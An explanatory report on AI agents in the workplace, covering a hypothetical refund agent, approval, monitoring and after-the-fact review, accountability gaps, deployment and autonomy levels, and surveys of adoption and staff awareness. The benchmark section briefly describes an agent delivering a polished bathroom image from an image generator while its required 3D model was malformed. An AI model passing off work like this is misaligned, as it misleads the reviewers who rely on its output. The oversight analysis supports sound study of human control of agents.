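# Agentic AI in the workplace and human oversight of automated decisions

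## What is an AI agent at work, and what does overseeing one involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions through software tools without a person directing each one. Such systems are also called "agentic AI". Most agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Developers connect the model to databases, email, payment systems and other tools the job requires. Organisations use agents to write software, compile reports, enter data and deal with customers. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects more uses to follow, and its January 2026 report gave filtering job applicants and flagging suspicious insurance claims as possible examples.

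An agent's work includes automated decisions, which are decisions about a person, a case or a transaction that software makes, or shapes so strongly that people contribute little. Organisations made automated decisions long before they had agents, and they have always needed a way to find the wrong ones and someone accountable for them. Agents make both harder because nobody wrote down in advance what the agent would do.

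### Who chooses the next step

In fixed-rule automation, a programmer chooses every step beforehand. A retailer might have a rule to refund the card if the item came back within 30 days and cost less than £50. The same input always leads to the same action, and anyone who wonders why a customer got no refund can read the rule.

A person using a chatbot decides each step. For example, an employee pastes in a customer's complaint and asks for a reply, and the chatbot writes a draft and stops. It is still up to the employee to look up the order, correct the draft and send it.

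In an AI agent, the model chooses what to do at each step. It plans, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it finishes the task or stops to request help.

Plenty of products fall between these types. *Building effective agents*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in December 2024, defines a "workflow" as a system in which language models and tools follow code paths that a programmer laid down, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process. By this definition, a system that uses a language model to sort emails into three piles, and ordinary code to deal with each pile, is a workflow, even if its seller calls it an agent. The ICO has seen the label "AI agent" applied to chatbots with no connection to outside tools, so a survey that asks companies whether they "use agents" may be counting quite different things.

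Anthropic advised picking the simplest design that works. Workflows are more predictable, and agents are worth their extra cost on open-ended problems where nobody knows in advance how many steps the job will take.

### One run of a refund agent

An online retailer might give its 1,000 daily refund requests to an agent. The agent reads the order history, decides whether to give a refund and how much, sends the money, and writes to the customer. This retailer is hypothetical, but the design is ordinary. Anthropic described customer-support agents that look up order histories and issue refunds. A year later, the ICO found organisations using agents to check complaints against several customer systems, but it described automated refunds as a future use.

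A run begins with a goal. For example, a customer writes to a retailer that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and she wants her money back. The retailer's software passes her message to the model with standing instructions to settle the request under the refund policy and never refund more than the customer spent. The model produces a plan to find the order, check the policy, decide, pay and reply.

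The model only generates output such as text, so it cannot open the order database itself. It produces a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, here the order-lookup tool and an order number. Ordinary software around the model runs the lookup and returns the result, called the *observation*. It shows that the parcel arrived twelve days ago and that the £60 the customer paid was for a kettle and a toaster sold together.

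The plan has no step for this, and a fixed rule would have halted or paid the wrong sum. The agent makes another tool call to fetch the policy on bundles, finds a method for splitting the price and works out that the kettle's share is £35. It then calls the payment tool, then the email tool, and the run ends. Developers often also add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps, to end runs that would otherwise continue.

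The refund agent could also have stopped to ask for the information it lacked, instead of filling the gap itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent files receipts from a business trip and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks the employee whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

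Which of these happens depends on the model's training and the instructions it is given. Anthropic trains its models to pause when a situation is ambiguous. It reports that its model checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This is somewhat encouraging, but an agent can only ask about a doubt that it registers. *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), a summary of European regulatory advice by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists as a myth that automated systems reliably hand over to people in unusual situations. Most of these systems cannot judge their own limits well enough to do this.

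### What agents can do in late 2026

Refunds are fairly simple work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers harder work and measures how often an agent can complete a real freelance project to a professional standard. It includes 240 projects in 23 categories, among them architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The professionals who originally did the projects took a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

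The agent receives the client's brief and the input files. For each project, three human evaluators independently compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The main measure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5% on the index. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a report from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better working conditions account for some of the rise, along with better models.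 For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours a project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts.

The best agent can now finish 41.3% of these projects unaided, which gives organisations a reason to hand over much more than refunds. The index provides little evidence about the refund agent, because it excludes projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, and a success rate on long creative and technical jobs can't be converted into an error rate on short clerical ones.

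It does show that checking an agent's work can take more than looking at the final result. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image, but the Center for AI Safety found that it came from an image generator rather than from the 3D model, which was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to see this. The Center also tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. The human evaluators in the original study needed only 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, but they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a supervisor at the retailer does not have.

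### Where a person can step in

Human oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct, override and stop what an automated system does. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines it more narrowly, requiring at least one human operator who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A person who watches a screen but cannot stop a payment would not meet that definition.

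The refund run offers several openings, and each later one comes with more already done.

| Point in the run | What a person can do | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request arrives | Choose the agent's tools, cap the sums, write the instructions | Nothing |
| After the plan | Edit or reject the plan | The agent has read the customer's message |
| Before the payment call | Approve, change or refuse the refund | The agent has read the order and settled on a sum |
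| Between payment and email | Hold the email, try to recall the money | The retailer has paid |
| After the run | Correct the outcome, change the instructions | The customer has the money and the message |

The advance controls in the first row can strongly limit what an agent does. Without the payment tool, for example, it can only recommend refunds. These settings determine the agent's autonomy level, meaning how much it may do before it must involve a person. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the same company as the researchers. It found that the developers put real effort into such controls and into planning jointly with the agent, as well as into watching it and reviewing its work. But a person who sets a cap in advance does not review each case that comes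 up months later. Oversight of individual cases takes three forms.

**Approval before action** means the agent waits for a person's consent before it acts. Anthropic's coding agent works this way by default. It can read files freely but must ask before it changes anything, as Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains. At the retailer, approval can stop a wrong refund before any money moves, which the other two forms can't reliably do. But it takes a lot of staff time. If each check takes three minutes, 1,000 checks a day take 50 hours.

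Approval covers only the actions that trigger it. If the agent needs consent to pay, the approver never sees a customer whom it wrongly refuses, because a refusal involves no payment. Approving a whole plan at the start has a similar gap. Anthropic offers that option because users sometimes tune out a long series of separate requests. The user can still step in later, but the plan for the kettle didn't mention bundles, so a person who approved it would not have approved any way of splitting the price.

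An employee's click does not turn an automated decision into a human one. If an employee approves every refund within two seconds, they contribute little and the decision is still automated in substance. Fox Rothschild lists the belief that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it among the twelve myths.

**Monitoring** means that a person watches the agent at work and steps in when something looks wrong. It works well for problems that build up visibly, such as five refunds to one customer in an hour or a daily total at three times its usual level. The person can halt the agent and limit the damage, though the first few payments will already have gone out. Monitoring is weak against a single bad refund. At 1,000 requests over a ten-hour day, one arrives every 36 seconds on average, and the agent may finish a run before anyone has read the customer's message. Radical Compliance's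 *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* quotes the EDPS's view that real-time oversight is potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. This requires a delay between output and effect, which a retailer can create by holding each payment for an hour.

**Review afterwards** means that a person checks all or a sample of the finished work. This is too late to stop a wrong refund, but it can correct some mistakes and prevent similar ones. It can also cover refusals if the reviewer draws the sample from all decisions, not just payments. Small samples miss many mistakes. If 10 of the day's 1,000 decisions are wrong and a supervisor checks 50 at random, the sample will contain on average one wrong decision every two days, and the supervisor still has to recognise it.

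Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone. The email about the kettle may be courteous and the sum plausible, and the reviewer can learn only from the log of tool calls that the agent applied last year's policy on bundles. One mistake can also lead to another, so the error a reviewer finds may have begun much earlier in the run.

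These forms of oversight also have other widely used names. The New Zealand AI Forum's guide *Define Human Oversight Points* calls approval of each decision "human-in-the-loop" and real-time monitoring "human-on-the-loop". Mitchell and colleagues use the first term more broadly, for any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. A company that says it has a human in the loop has therefore not specified what that person can stop.

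An organisation can combine these forms of oversight. The retailer might require approval above £200, watch the daily totals and review a sample of everything else. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) advises organisations to match oversight to the level of risk, with more formal and robust processes where a decision could seriously affect people's rights. It also advises them to define and document their oversight in every case.

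### Finding an error and answering for it

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, put it right and bear the consequences. Accountability and oversight can each exist without the other, although people often treat accountability as the natural result of oversight.

Suppose an analyst at the retailer notices that the agent has overpaid on every bundle since March. She tells customer service, which says the IT department runs the agent. IT says it only installed the product, and the supplier says the retailer wrote the refund policy, so nobody has to fix the error even though it has been found.

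Suppose the retailer has named its head of customer service as the agent's owner, and the agent starts refusing valid claims from customers who paid with gift cards. The owner is fully accountable for these refusals but may never learn of any of them, because no alert goes off and most of the customers give up.

Filling the first gap takes someone with the authority to act, and filling the second takes detection. Singapore's government tries to combine the two. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, tells organisations to make people meaningfully accountable by defining the checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. A checkpoint identifies who approved a decision, but that person may have lacked the time or information to spot a mistake, and may be the most junior person involved. The EDPS holds that organisations, and above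 all the decision makers who choose to use automated systems, must answer for what those systems decide. It also observes that the operators at the last step often get the blame for poor outcomes. At the retailer, that operator would be the employee with three minutes for each refund.

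## Where in an organisation are agents deployed, and how widely?

The retailer's refund agent could be a feature that one employee switched on, or a system that settles refunds for every shop and website the company runs. Both might use the same model and tools, but they differ in deployment level, meaning where in the organisation the agent sits. The deployment level affects how many customers a mistake reaches and which staff can notice it.

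A tool-level agent is a feature of software that staff already use. A team-level agent is part of one group's shared work, and an organisation-level agent runs across departments under central control. These levels have no agreed definitions, and vendors, consultancies and government statisticians define them to suit their own purposes. This is one reason their adoption figures are hard to compare.

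### The refund agent at each level

Suppose the retailer's customer-service staff answer emails in a help-desk program. The vendor adds an agent, and either switches it on for every client or lets users turn it on themselves. One clerk turns it on. The agent now works through her queue under her login, so it can open any order and pay any refund that she can. Its history appears in her account, and the vendor may keep a copy. Unless the program labels the agent's actions, her manager sees only refunds issued in her name, including ones she never looked at. The agent affects the forty or so customers a day whose messages reach her. She or an IT administrator who knows about it can turn it off in seconds. The vendor can also change or withdraw it without asking the retailer.

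At team level, the customer-service manager decides that the whole group will use one agent on its shared inbox. Somebody in the team or in IT builds it, and the manager turns it on. It may run under a shared account that covers every job the team does, which can give the agent wider access than any single clerk has. Everyone in the team can in principle read its records. The agent affects all the customers who write to that inbox, as well as colleagues elsewhere, such as the finance staff who reconcile the refunds. The manager can stop the agent, but a clerk who spots a wrong refund may only be able to reverse that payment and tell the manager.

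At organisation level, the central IT department connects a single agent to orders, payments, stock and accounts, and gives it its own identity and permissions. The agent handles all 1,000 requests a day. Its records go to a central log that administrators can read, but the clerk handling a customer's complaint may have no access to it. Administrators can halt the agent everywhere at once, but this also halts every correct refund, so a team that notices a fault has to persuade them that stopping the agent is justified. Commercial products concentrate control in a similar way. In Microsoft's administration centre for its office software, only staff in two senior administrator roles can approve requests for new agents. Others can see problems on the dashboard but can't act on them.

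The customer with the broken kettle would get the same £35 in all three cases. But if the agent has the bundle policy wrong, the clerk's private version misprices a few orders a week, while the central one misprices every bundle the company sells. The error may well last longer in the clerk's version, because only the clerk sees that agent's work and the errors are too small to show up in the company's totals.

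### Published schemes

Microsoft, whose products let customers build their own agents, has published detailed rules for doing so. Its *Implement a zoned governance strategy* divides agent building into three zones. In the first, any employee can build an agent for personal or team use from content they can already open. The agent stays private, has read-only access and runs with the permissions of the person using it. In the second, IT-approved makers build agents for other teams and departments, with help from a coach and a review by IT. In the third, professional developers build the agents that the whole organisation depends on, under the strictest security controls.

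The refund agent does not fit into the first zone, because paying a refund requires more than read-only access. A clerk there could have an agent find the order and draft a reply, but would have to make the payment herself. However, these zones apply to agents that people build with Microsoft's tools. An agent built into another company's help-desk program could pay refunds at tool level without passing through any of them.

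It is unclear which zone team agents belong in. Microsoft lists "personal and team productivity agents" under the first zone and "team or department agents" under the second. Elsewhere, Microsoft calls the zones personal productivity, collaboration and enterprise managed, and puts team-based development in the second. Microsoft's *Evolving Governance* sorts agents both by audience and exposure and by complexity and risk. This works for agents with few users and little power, or with many users and a great deal of power. It doesn't clearly place a payroll clerk's private agent that changes employees' bank details, which has only one user but could do serious harm.

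*Governance Zones*, an unofficial scheme for financial firms, borrows the three-zone structure and calls the zones personal, team and enterprise. Agents move from one zone to the next as they develop, so each zone is a stage of development as well as a place in the firm. A personal agent needs no approval, a team agent needs a manager's, and an enterprise agent needs a governance committee's. Under the scheme, firms keep a personal agent's records for 30 days, a team agent's for one year and an enterprise agent's for ten. If the clerk's refund agent followed the personal rule, a customer who challenged a refusal after six weeks would find that the log had been deleted.

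These schemes also include tools that stricter definitions would not count as agents. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company lets its own staff build everything from simple personal helpers to company-wide systems. Less technical employees can build only tools that retrieve company information, for example by finding and quoting the holiday policy. Microsoft calls such a tool an agent, although it is close to the mislabelled chatbots that the ICO described.

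### How much the agent may do alone

Deployment level and autonomy level are different things, though they are easy to confuse. A company-wide agent might only suggest refunds for clerks to pay, while a feature switched on by one clerk might pay them without her approval.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The table applies the levels to the refund agent, with a customer-service employee as the user.

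| Level and user's role | What the refund agent does | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Looks up an order or suggests wording on request | Plans the work and makes every decision |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out some of the steps | Edits the plan, does the other steps, can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice along the way | Answers questions and requests changes |
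| 4. Approver | Does everything except certain actions, such as payments above £200 | Approves or refuses those actions, and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5. Observer | Does everything | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

The levels differ more in practice than their names suggest. At level 3, the employee can pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but may be unable to take over the work. At level 5, her only control is an emergency switch that stops everything, so she cannot correct an individual refund while the agent is running.

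Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that it need not depend on how capable the agent is or where it runs. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The researchers distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the range of things an agent can do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unattended in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. For the retailer, removing the payment tool would limit the agent's agency, while adding an approval step would limit its autonomy, though either would prevent unapproved payments.

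The framework fits less well when an agent serves the public. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which at the retailer is the customer. The customer can't edit the plan or stop the run. An employee can, but that employee didn't make the request and may not be watching. Anyone who calls the refund agent "level 4" therefore also needs to specify whose approval it waits for.

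The word "agent" also applies only loosely at Level 1. Feng and colleagues say the "copilot" label on many AI products, such as Microsoft Copilot, suits this level because the user plans the work and the software helps when asked. Such a system does not pursue a goal over several steps by itself, so survey counts of agents will be much higher if they include it.

Feng and colleagues propose a test to establish which level a product is at. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with a person who gives approvals, and then with more and more help, until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The least help with which it passes determines its level. Because the test partly measures skill, an incompetent agent that never consulted anyone would fail repeatedly and end up with a low level or none, although in use it would act entirely alone. Feng and colleagues also suggest that an outside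 body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment, since either change can affect when it asks for help.

Some organisations may soon use the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts all five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It places them in a long line of such scales, beginning with a ten-level one for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known modern example is the scale for self-driving cars, which regulators and manufacturers share, but there is no comparable scale for agents yet.

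Most people who use agents for programming seem to stay well short of level 5. *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the programming question-and-answer website Stack Overflow, found that 63% of technologists rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and about 60% block them from making system changes without approval. Business leaders expect agents to become more independent. In a spring 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 61% thought that most of their organisation's agents would be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them. These respondents run agent programmes, so their forecast is better evidence of what they are planning for than of what will happen.

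### How common agents are

Agents are now common among programmers, but there is no reliable recent figure for other occupations or for organisations as a whole. Published figures range from about 1% of UK firms to 81% of software engineers. Part of this gap is real, because programmers adopted agents early and use grew quickly in the year or so between the oldest and newest surveys. The rest arises because the surveyors questioned different groups and counted different things.

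In late April 2026, 1,100 developers and other working professionals answered Stack Overflow's question, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" Of these, 59% said yes, up from 31% a year earlier, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The question is about the individual's own work, so a "yes" could refer to a private coding assistant or a company-wide system.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups surveyed may differ in who they are. The 31% comes from the much larger annual survey, which covered more than 49,000 developers, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Participation is voluntary, and Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Sampling error is far too small to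 explain the rise of 28 percentage points, since the margin on 59% would be about three points either way if the 1,100 were a random sample. The share who use no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%, which is odd in a year when nearly every other survey found AI use growing.

Some of the rise may be a change of vocabulary. The share of Stack Overflow respondents who chose a separate answer for AI-assisted technology "that is not autonomous" fell from 37% to 16%. Many people had presumably moved on to real agents, but others may have kept the same product and started calling it an agent, as its vendor now did. Stack Overflow notes that companies package more and more of their AI as agents. GitHub Copilot, the most popular coding tool in the survey, began as an autocomplete feature and later gained a mode that carries out whole tasks. Two programmers with the same subscription could therefore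 use it very differently and both truthfully say that they use an agent.

A different survey of programmers found much higher use. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026), published in August by a company that sells workflow software to engineers, reports that 80.8% of respondents use agents at least daily, up from 47.3% a year earlier. When asked about their team, 49.1% said that agents were in production or core to how they ship software, though one member's agent can count for the whole team in that question. Four months of growth can hardly explain the gap between Stack Overflow's 37% and Temporal's 80.8%. A vendor's audience probably includes more engineers whose job is building automated systems.

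**Business leaders.** Deloitte's spring survey comes closest to measuring organisation-level use. It covered 501 people in the United States, from senior managers to chief executives, who were directly involved in their organisation's plans for agents. About 42% said their organisation was still testing a small number of agents or had a few deployments, 43% said it was expanding its use of agents across functions, and 15% said it had reached large-scale use of multiple agents working together.

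The 15% is a share of organisations that were at least piloting agents, not of all American companies, because Deloitte surveyed no others. Even among these committed adopters, large coordinated systems are unusual. Companies that had scaled up their use of agents had mostly done so for repetitive, lower-risk work in areas such as customer service, IT and engineering. The refund agent is a typical example. Many companies were also adding agents to existing processes rather than redesigning the work. One architect at a healthcare company said that redesign was too expensive and that adding agents to existing processes was the only way to show a return within months. If that is common, a company can have agents in many departments while each one still does a small piece of an old procedure.

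Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* report, published in January 2026. Of those surveyed, 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least "moderately" by 2027. This is a prediction, and "moderately" is a vague term.

**Firms in general.** *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is better designed for counting companies, though it is now out of date. Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees. They spoke to the person responsible for technology and weighted the answers to match the size and sector of British firms. Only 16% of businesses used any AI, and 7% of those, or about 1% of all firms, used "agentic AI". This estimate is best treated as a starting point, because it is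 based on only 59 businesses, which makes the details uncertain, and the fieldwork ended before most of the growth that other surveys have recorded.

Even the 1% may include systems that are not agents in the current sense. DSIT's glossary gives autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation as examples of agentic AI. Robotic process automation is software that follows fixed rules to repeat a series of clicks and keystrokes, for instance to copy invoices from one program to another. Some results suggest that respondents had older technology in mind. About 13% of the businesses with agentic AI said they had used it for more than two years, which would mean they started by early 2023, when hardly any company had a working agent based on a language model. The combined farming, mining, manufacturing and energy sector was the most likely to report agentic AI, slightly ahead of information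 and communication.

Respondents may not have known what "agentic AI" meant. In 100 follow-up interviews, few people were familiar with the term, and very few could explain how it worked. The figure could be too high if managers reported old automation scripts as agentic AI, or too low if they left out real agents that came as features of software the company already had. DSIT also acknowledges that the survey misses "shadow AI", which staff use without the organisation's knowledge.

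The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has much newer figures on AI use, but none for agents. In June 2026, 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees reported using at least one AI technology, compared with about 12% in September 2023. The ONS categories are large language models, visual content creation, two kinds of machine learning, robotics and "other". A firm that uses an agent to handle refunds would presumably report large language models, as would a firm whose director occasionally uses a chatbot to write a slogan, so their answers would not show which one uses an agent.

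The ONS figures show how much estimates of AI use depend on who replies. In a separate survey over almost the same period, 55% of employed people in Great Britain said they used AI, 20 percentage points more than the share of businesses. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey of individuals includes self-employed people and counts AI use for education. But the ONS also points out that employees may be using AI tools independently, which their company may not know about. In a survey of senior executives from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, cited by the ONS, 71% of UK firms reported using AI. Estimates of general AI use in one country can therefore differ by a factor of two, and estimates of agent use could easily differ more, because people are unsure what "agent" means.

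Of the surveys of workers, Gallup's has the strongest sampling, because it recruits its panel of American adults at random. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of US employees used AI in their jobs every day in August 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Gallup asked about AI in general, but anyone who knowingly uses an agent is using AI, so the share of employees who knowingly use one every day can't be much above 16%. Most daily AI users probably use something simpler. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* cites an earlier Gallup survey in which about six in ten workplace AI users relied on chatbots or virtual assistants. The Stack Overflow survey's daily figure of 37% is therefore a poor guide to other occupations.

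Gallup also found that 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices, but elsewhere on the same page it describes this as 49% of US organisations. The two percentages can be very different, because a chain with 50,000 employees counts the same as a small shop when counting companies, but thousands of times as much when counting workers.

Two other surveys of workers cover agents, but neither gives a simple count of users. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) covers 20,000 people in ten countries, all of whom already use AI. It classes 16% of them as "Frontier Professionals", who use agents for multi-step work and build systems of several agents. They also regularly rethink their workflows and help to set shared standards for AI, so the 16% might exclude some people who use agents every day. The consultancy BCG has reported a rise from 13%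 to 30% in agents built into workflows, which is a stricter test than whether anyone has used one.

Public bodies sometimes measure AI adoption by counting use cases instead of people or firms. The New Zealand Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* found 545 use cases in 59 public organisations, up from 272 in 70 organisations in the previous round. Agentic AI was the third most common technology, behind generative AI and natural language processing and ahead of machine learning, though the agency gives no number for it. The count can include use cases that are still being planned, and only 167 of the 545 were in operation. It also doesn't show how widely each one is used. An agent that assessed every benefit claim in the country and a three-person trial of meeting summaries would each count as one use case.

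### How one retailer could be counted

None of these surveys is obviously wrong by its own rules, but they can all count the same workplace differently. Suppose the retailer has 400 employees. Three of its clerks use the refund agent in the help-desk program, but the head of IT has never heard of the agent. The company's developers write code with GitHub Copilot, and the accounts department has an old script that copies invoices from one system to another. If we ignore which country each survey covers, they would record the retailer as follows.

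| Count | Who answers for the retailer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | A developer | User of agents, because of GitHub Copilot |
| DSIT | The head of IT | User of agentic AI if the invoice script comes to mind, otherwise probably a non-user |
| ONS business survey | Whoever completes the form | User of AI if that person reports the coding tool, with no category for agents |
| Gallup | One of the three clerks | Daily user of AI, with no question about agents |
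| Deloitte | The head of IT | Not in the survey, unless the head of IT considers the coding tool a pilot |

None of these answers records the refund agent itself. The developer and the head of IT might both report that the retailer uses agents, but neither would be thinking of the one that pays its customers' refunds.

The retailer's own records might not help either. Microsoft's agent registry for administrators covers anything AI-powered that performs tasks or interactions "autonomously or semi-autonomously", including agents built by Microsoft and its partners. The retailer could therefore have a long list of agents even if it had created none. The registry includes agents from other companies' platforms only if it can detect them through a connection. The help-desk program would need such a connection, but no one would think to set one up for an agent they did not know about. Administrators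 can also see unpublished agents from only one of Microsoft's building tools. They have strong control over the agents that do appear. They can decide who may find, use or create them, and can approve or block each one.

If the retailer then replaced the clerks' feature with a central refund agent, the head of IT would now tell DSIT that the company uses agentic AI. The company would also qualify for Deloitte's survey, most likely among the 42% with a few deployments. Both surveys would count it as a new adopter, although an agent had already been refunding its customers for months.

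## Do staff know that agents are at work around them?

One retailer's head of IT had never heard of the refund agent that three clerks used every day. In other cases, an IT department installs an agent and the clerks don't know it is there. A survey of how "aware" people are of agents can miss both cases, because awareness can mean four different things.

A clerk may have heard the term "AI agent" and understand it well enough to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. She may also know that an agent is handling refunds in her own department. When she opens a customer's file, she may know that the agent, not a colleague, decided on the £35 refund for the kettle. People don't always acquire this knowledge in that order. A clerk who has never heard the word "agent" may know that "the system" turned down a claim.

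To oversee an agent, staff mainly need to know that it is present and which actions it took. Most surveys instead ask whether respondents know the term and what it means, probably because researchers can ask that without knowing anything about the respondent's workplace.

### The term and its meaning

Most office workers have heard of AI agents, but far fewer can explain what one is. The broadest figures come from BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 white-collar employees, managers and leaders in 14 countries and regions. BCG advises companies on AI strategy, and it ends its findings with five recommendations for chief executives. The survey's figures on agents cover three different groups.

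| What respondents reported | Share | Who the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| They had heard of AI agents | 84% | All 11,749 respondents |
| They had a limited understanding of what agents are | 52% | All 11,749 respondents |
| Their organisation had integrated agents into workflows | 30% | The 9,923 who use AI at least several times a week |
| Their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI | 50% | The 8,849 who use AI that often and had heard of agents |

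The 84% is 12 percentage points higher than in 2025. It probably overstates how many people in an ordinary company have heard of agents, because leaders make up about a third of BCG's sample. The share ranged from 72% to 94% across the three ranks, presumably with frontline staff lowest and leaders highest. If so, about 75% of people would have heard of agents in a company with 80% frontline staff, 15% managers and 5% leaders.

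The share of respondents reporting a limited understanding of agents fell by 15 points in a year, and ranged from 39% to 61% depending on rank. It is harder to say how many people understand agents well, partly because respondents rated themselves. If the 52% with a limited understanding includes the 16% who had never heard of agents, 48% claim a better understanding, but if it doesn't, only 32% do.

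The finding on guidance draws on the fewest respondents. In its article on the survey, BCG (2026) reports that half of all respondents lack clear governance, but the question excluded a quarter of them. Those people use AI less or have never heard of agents, so they are unlikely to know more about the rules. Among those counted, 54% of frontline employees and 55% of managers saw no clear guidance, compared with 41% of leaders. Leaders may know of guidance that never reached their staff, or they may have written it and find it clearer than their staff do.

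*The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) tested whether 5,026 American knowledge workers understood what an AI agent is. It was published by Section, which sells companies help with adopting AI. Fewer than 10% of the workers could define an agent even roughly correctly in their own words, and 82% failed to identify what one is on a multiple-choice question. If that question had four options, blind guessing would have produced a 75% failure rate, so many people may have held a definite but mistaken idea.

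The two surveys covered different populations, but much of the gap between their results probably arises because one asked people to rate themselves and the other tested them. Some people may also have failed Section's test because "agent" is defined inconsistently. An employee who learned the word from a Microsoft tool that only looks up the holiday policy could reasonably give an answer that Section would mark wrong.

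A clerk can notice a bad refund without knowing the formal definition of an agent, but she needs to know that software can now decide on a refund and pay it without anyone telling it to. People who think an agent is a chatbot may not suspect one when they find a payment that nobody remembers making.

### Knowing that an agent is there

Surveys that appear to measure whether staff know of agents in their own workplace mostly measure whether an employer has said or done something about agents. In Section's survey, 69% of workers said their organisation had provided access to tools capable of running agents, encouraged staff to build agents, deployed them in a business process, or offered training. That 69% would include a worker who has never used her licence or who has only attended a single training session. Another 22% said their organisation had done nothing, and the remaining 9% or so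 presumably weren't sure.

Only 16% said they used an agentic tool at work. These people know about at least one agent, but the figure is little evidence of whether colleagues whose work that agent affects, such as the finance staff who reconcile the refund agent's payments, know about it too.

EY (2025), a firm that sells consulting on AI adoption, surveyed 1,148 American desk workers in August and September 2025, all at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Some 21% of those below vice-president level said their organisation had not clearly communicated its strategy on agents, compared with 9% of those at or above it. In the same survey, 83% said they had largely taught themselves to work with agentic AI. Even a clearly communicated strategy might tell staff very little about which agents are at work around them. A chief executive can announce that the company will use agents in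 customer service, for example, without any clerk learning that one is already answering her email.

People Managing People, which publishes articles and software reviews for HR managers, ran two surveys in December 2025. Of 1,000 workers, 78% had heard the term "AI agent" in a workplace context, and 42% said their employer had never mentioned agents. Of 379 HR professionals, 73% said their leadership had discussed, evaluated or announced the adoption of agents. The publisher concludes that these conversations are not always reaching employees. This may well be true, but the workers and the HR professionals did not come from matched companies, and leaders can discuss a product for months before they have anything to announce.

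In the same survey, 75% of workers believed that agents were "already in use or likely to be introduced" within 12 months. The published figure doesn't separate workers who thought agents were already in use from those who only expected them. In the HR survey, 21% said agents were already in use, so expectation probably accounts for much of the 75%.

Gallup's surveys have better samples and a clearer question, though they ask about AI in general. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports the answers of 23,068 American employees in August 2025. Some 37% said their organisation had implemented AI to improve its work, 40% said it had not, and 23% did not know. The share who did not know was 7% among leaders, 16% among managers and 26% among individual contributors. By the second quarter of 2026, the share answering "yes" had risen to 47%, but Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*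 reports that one in five employees still did not know.

Gallup also found that the answer options matter. Until May 2025 its question had no "don't know" option, and 44% said yes while 56% said no. Three months later, with the new option, "yes" was seven points lower and "no" was 16 points lower. Gallup warns against comparing the two surveys directly, but they suggest that many people who said their employer had no AI had been guessing. BCG's published answers on agents in workflows also leave no room for people who don't know, since "integrated" (30%), "used experimentally" (50%) and "not yet deployed" (20%) add up to 100%.

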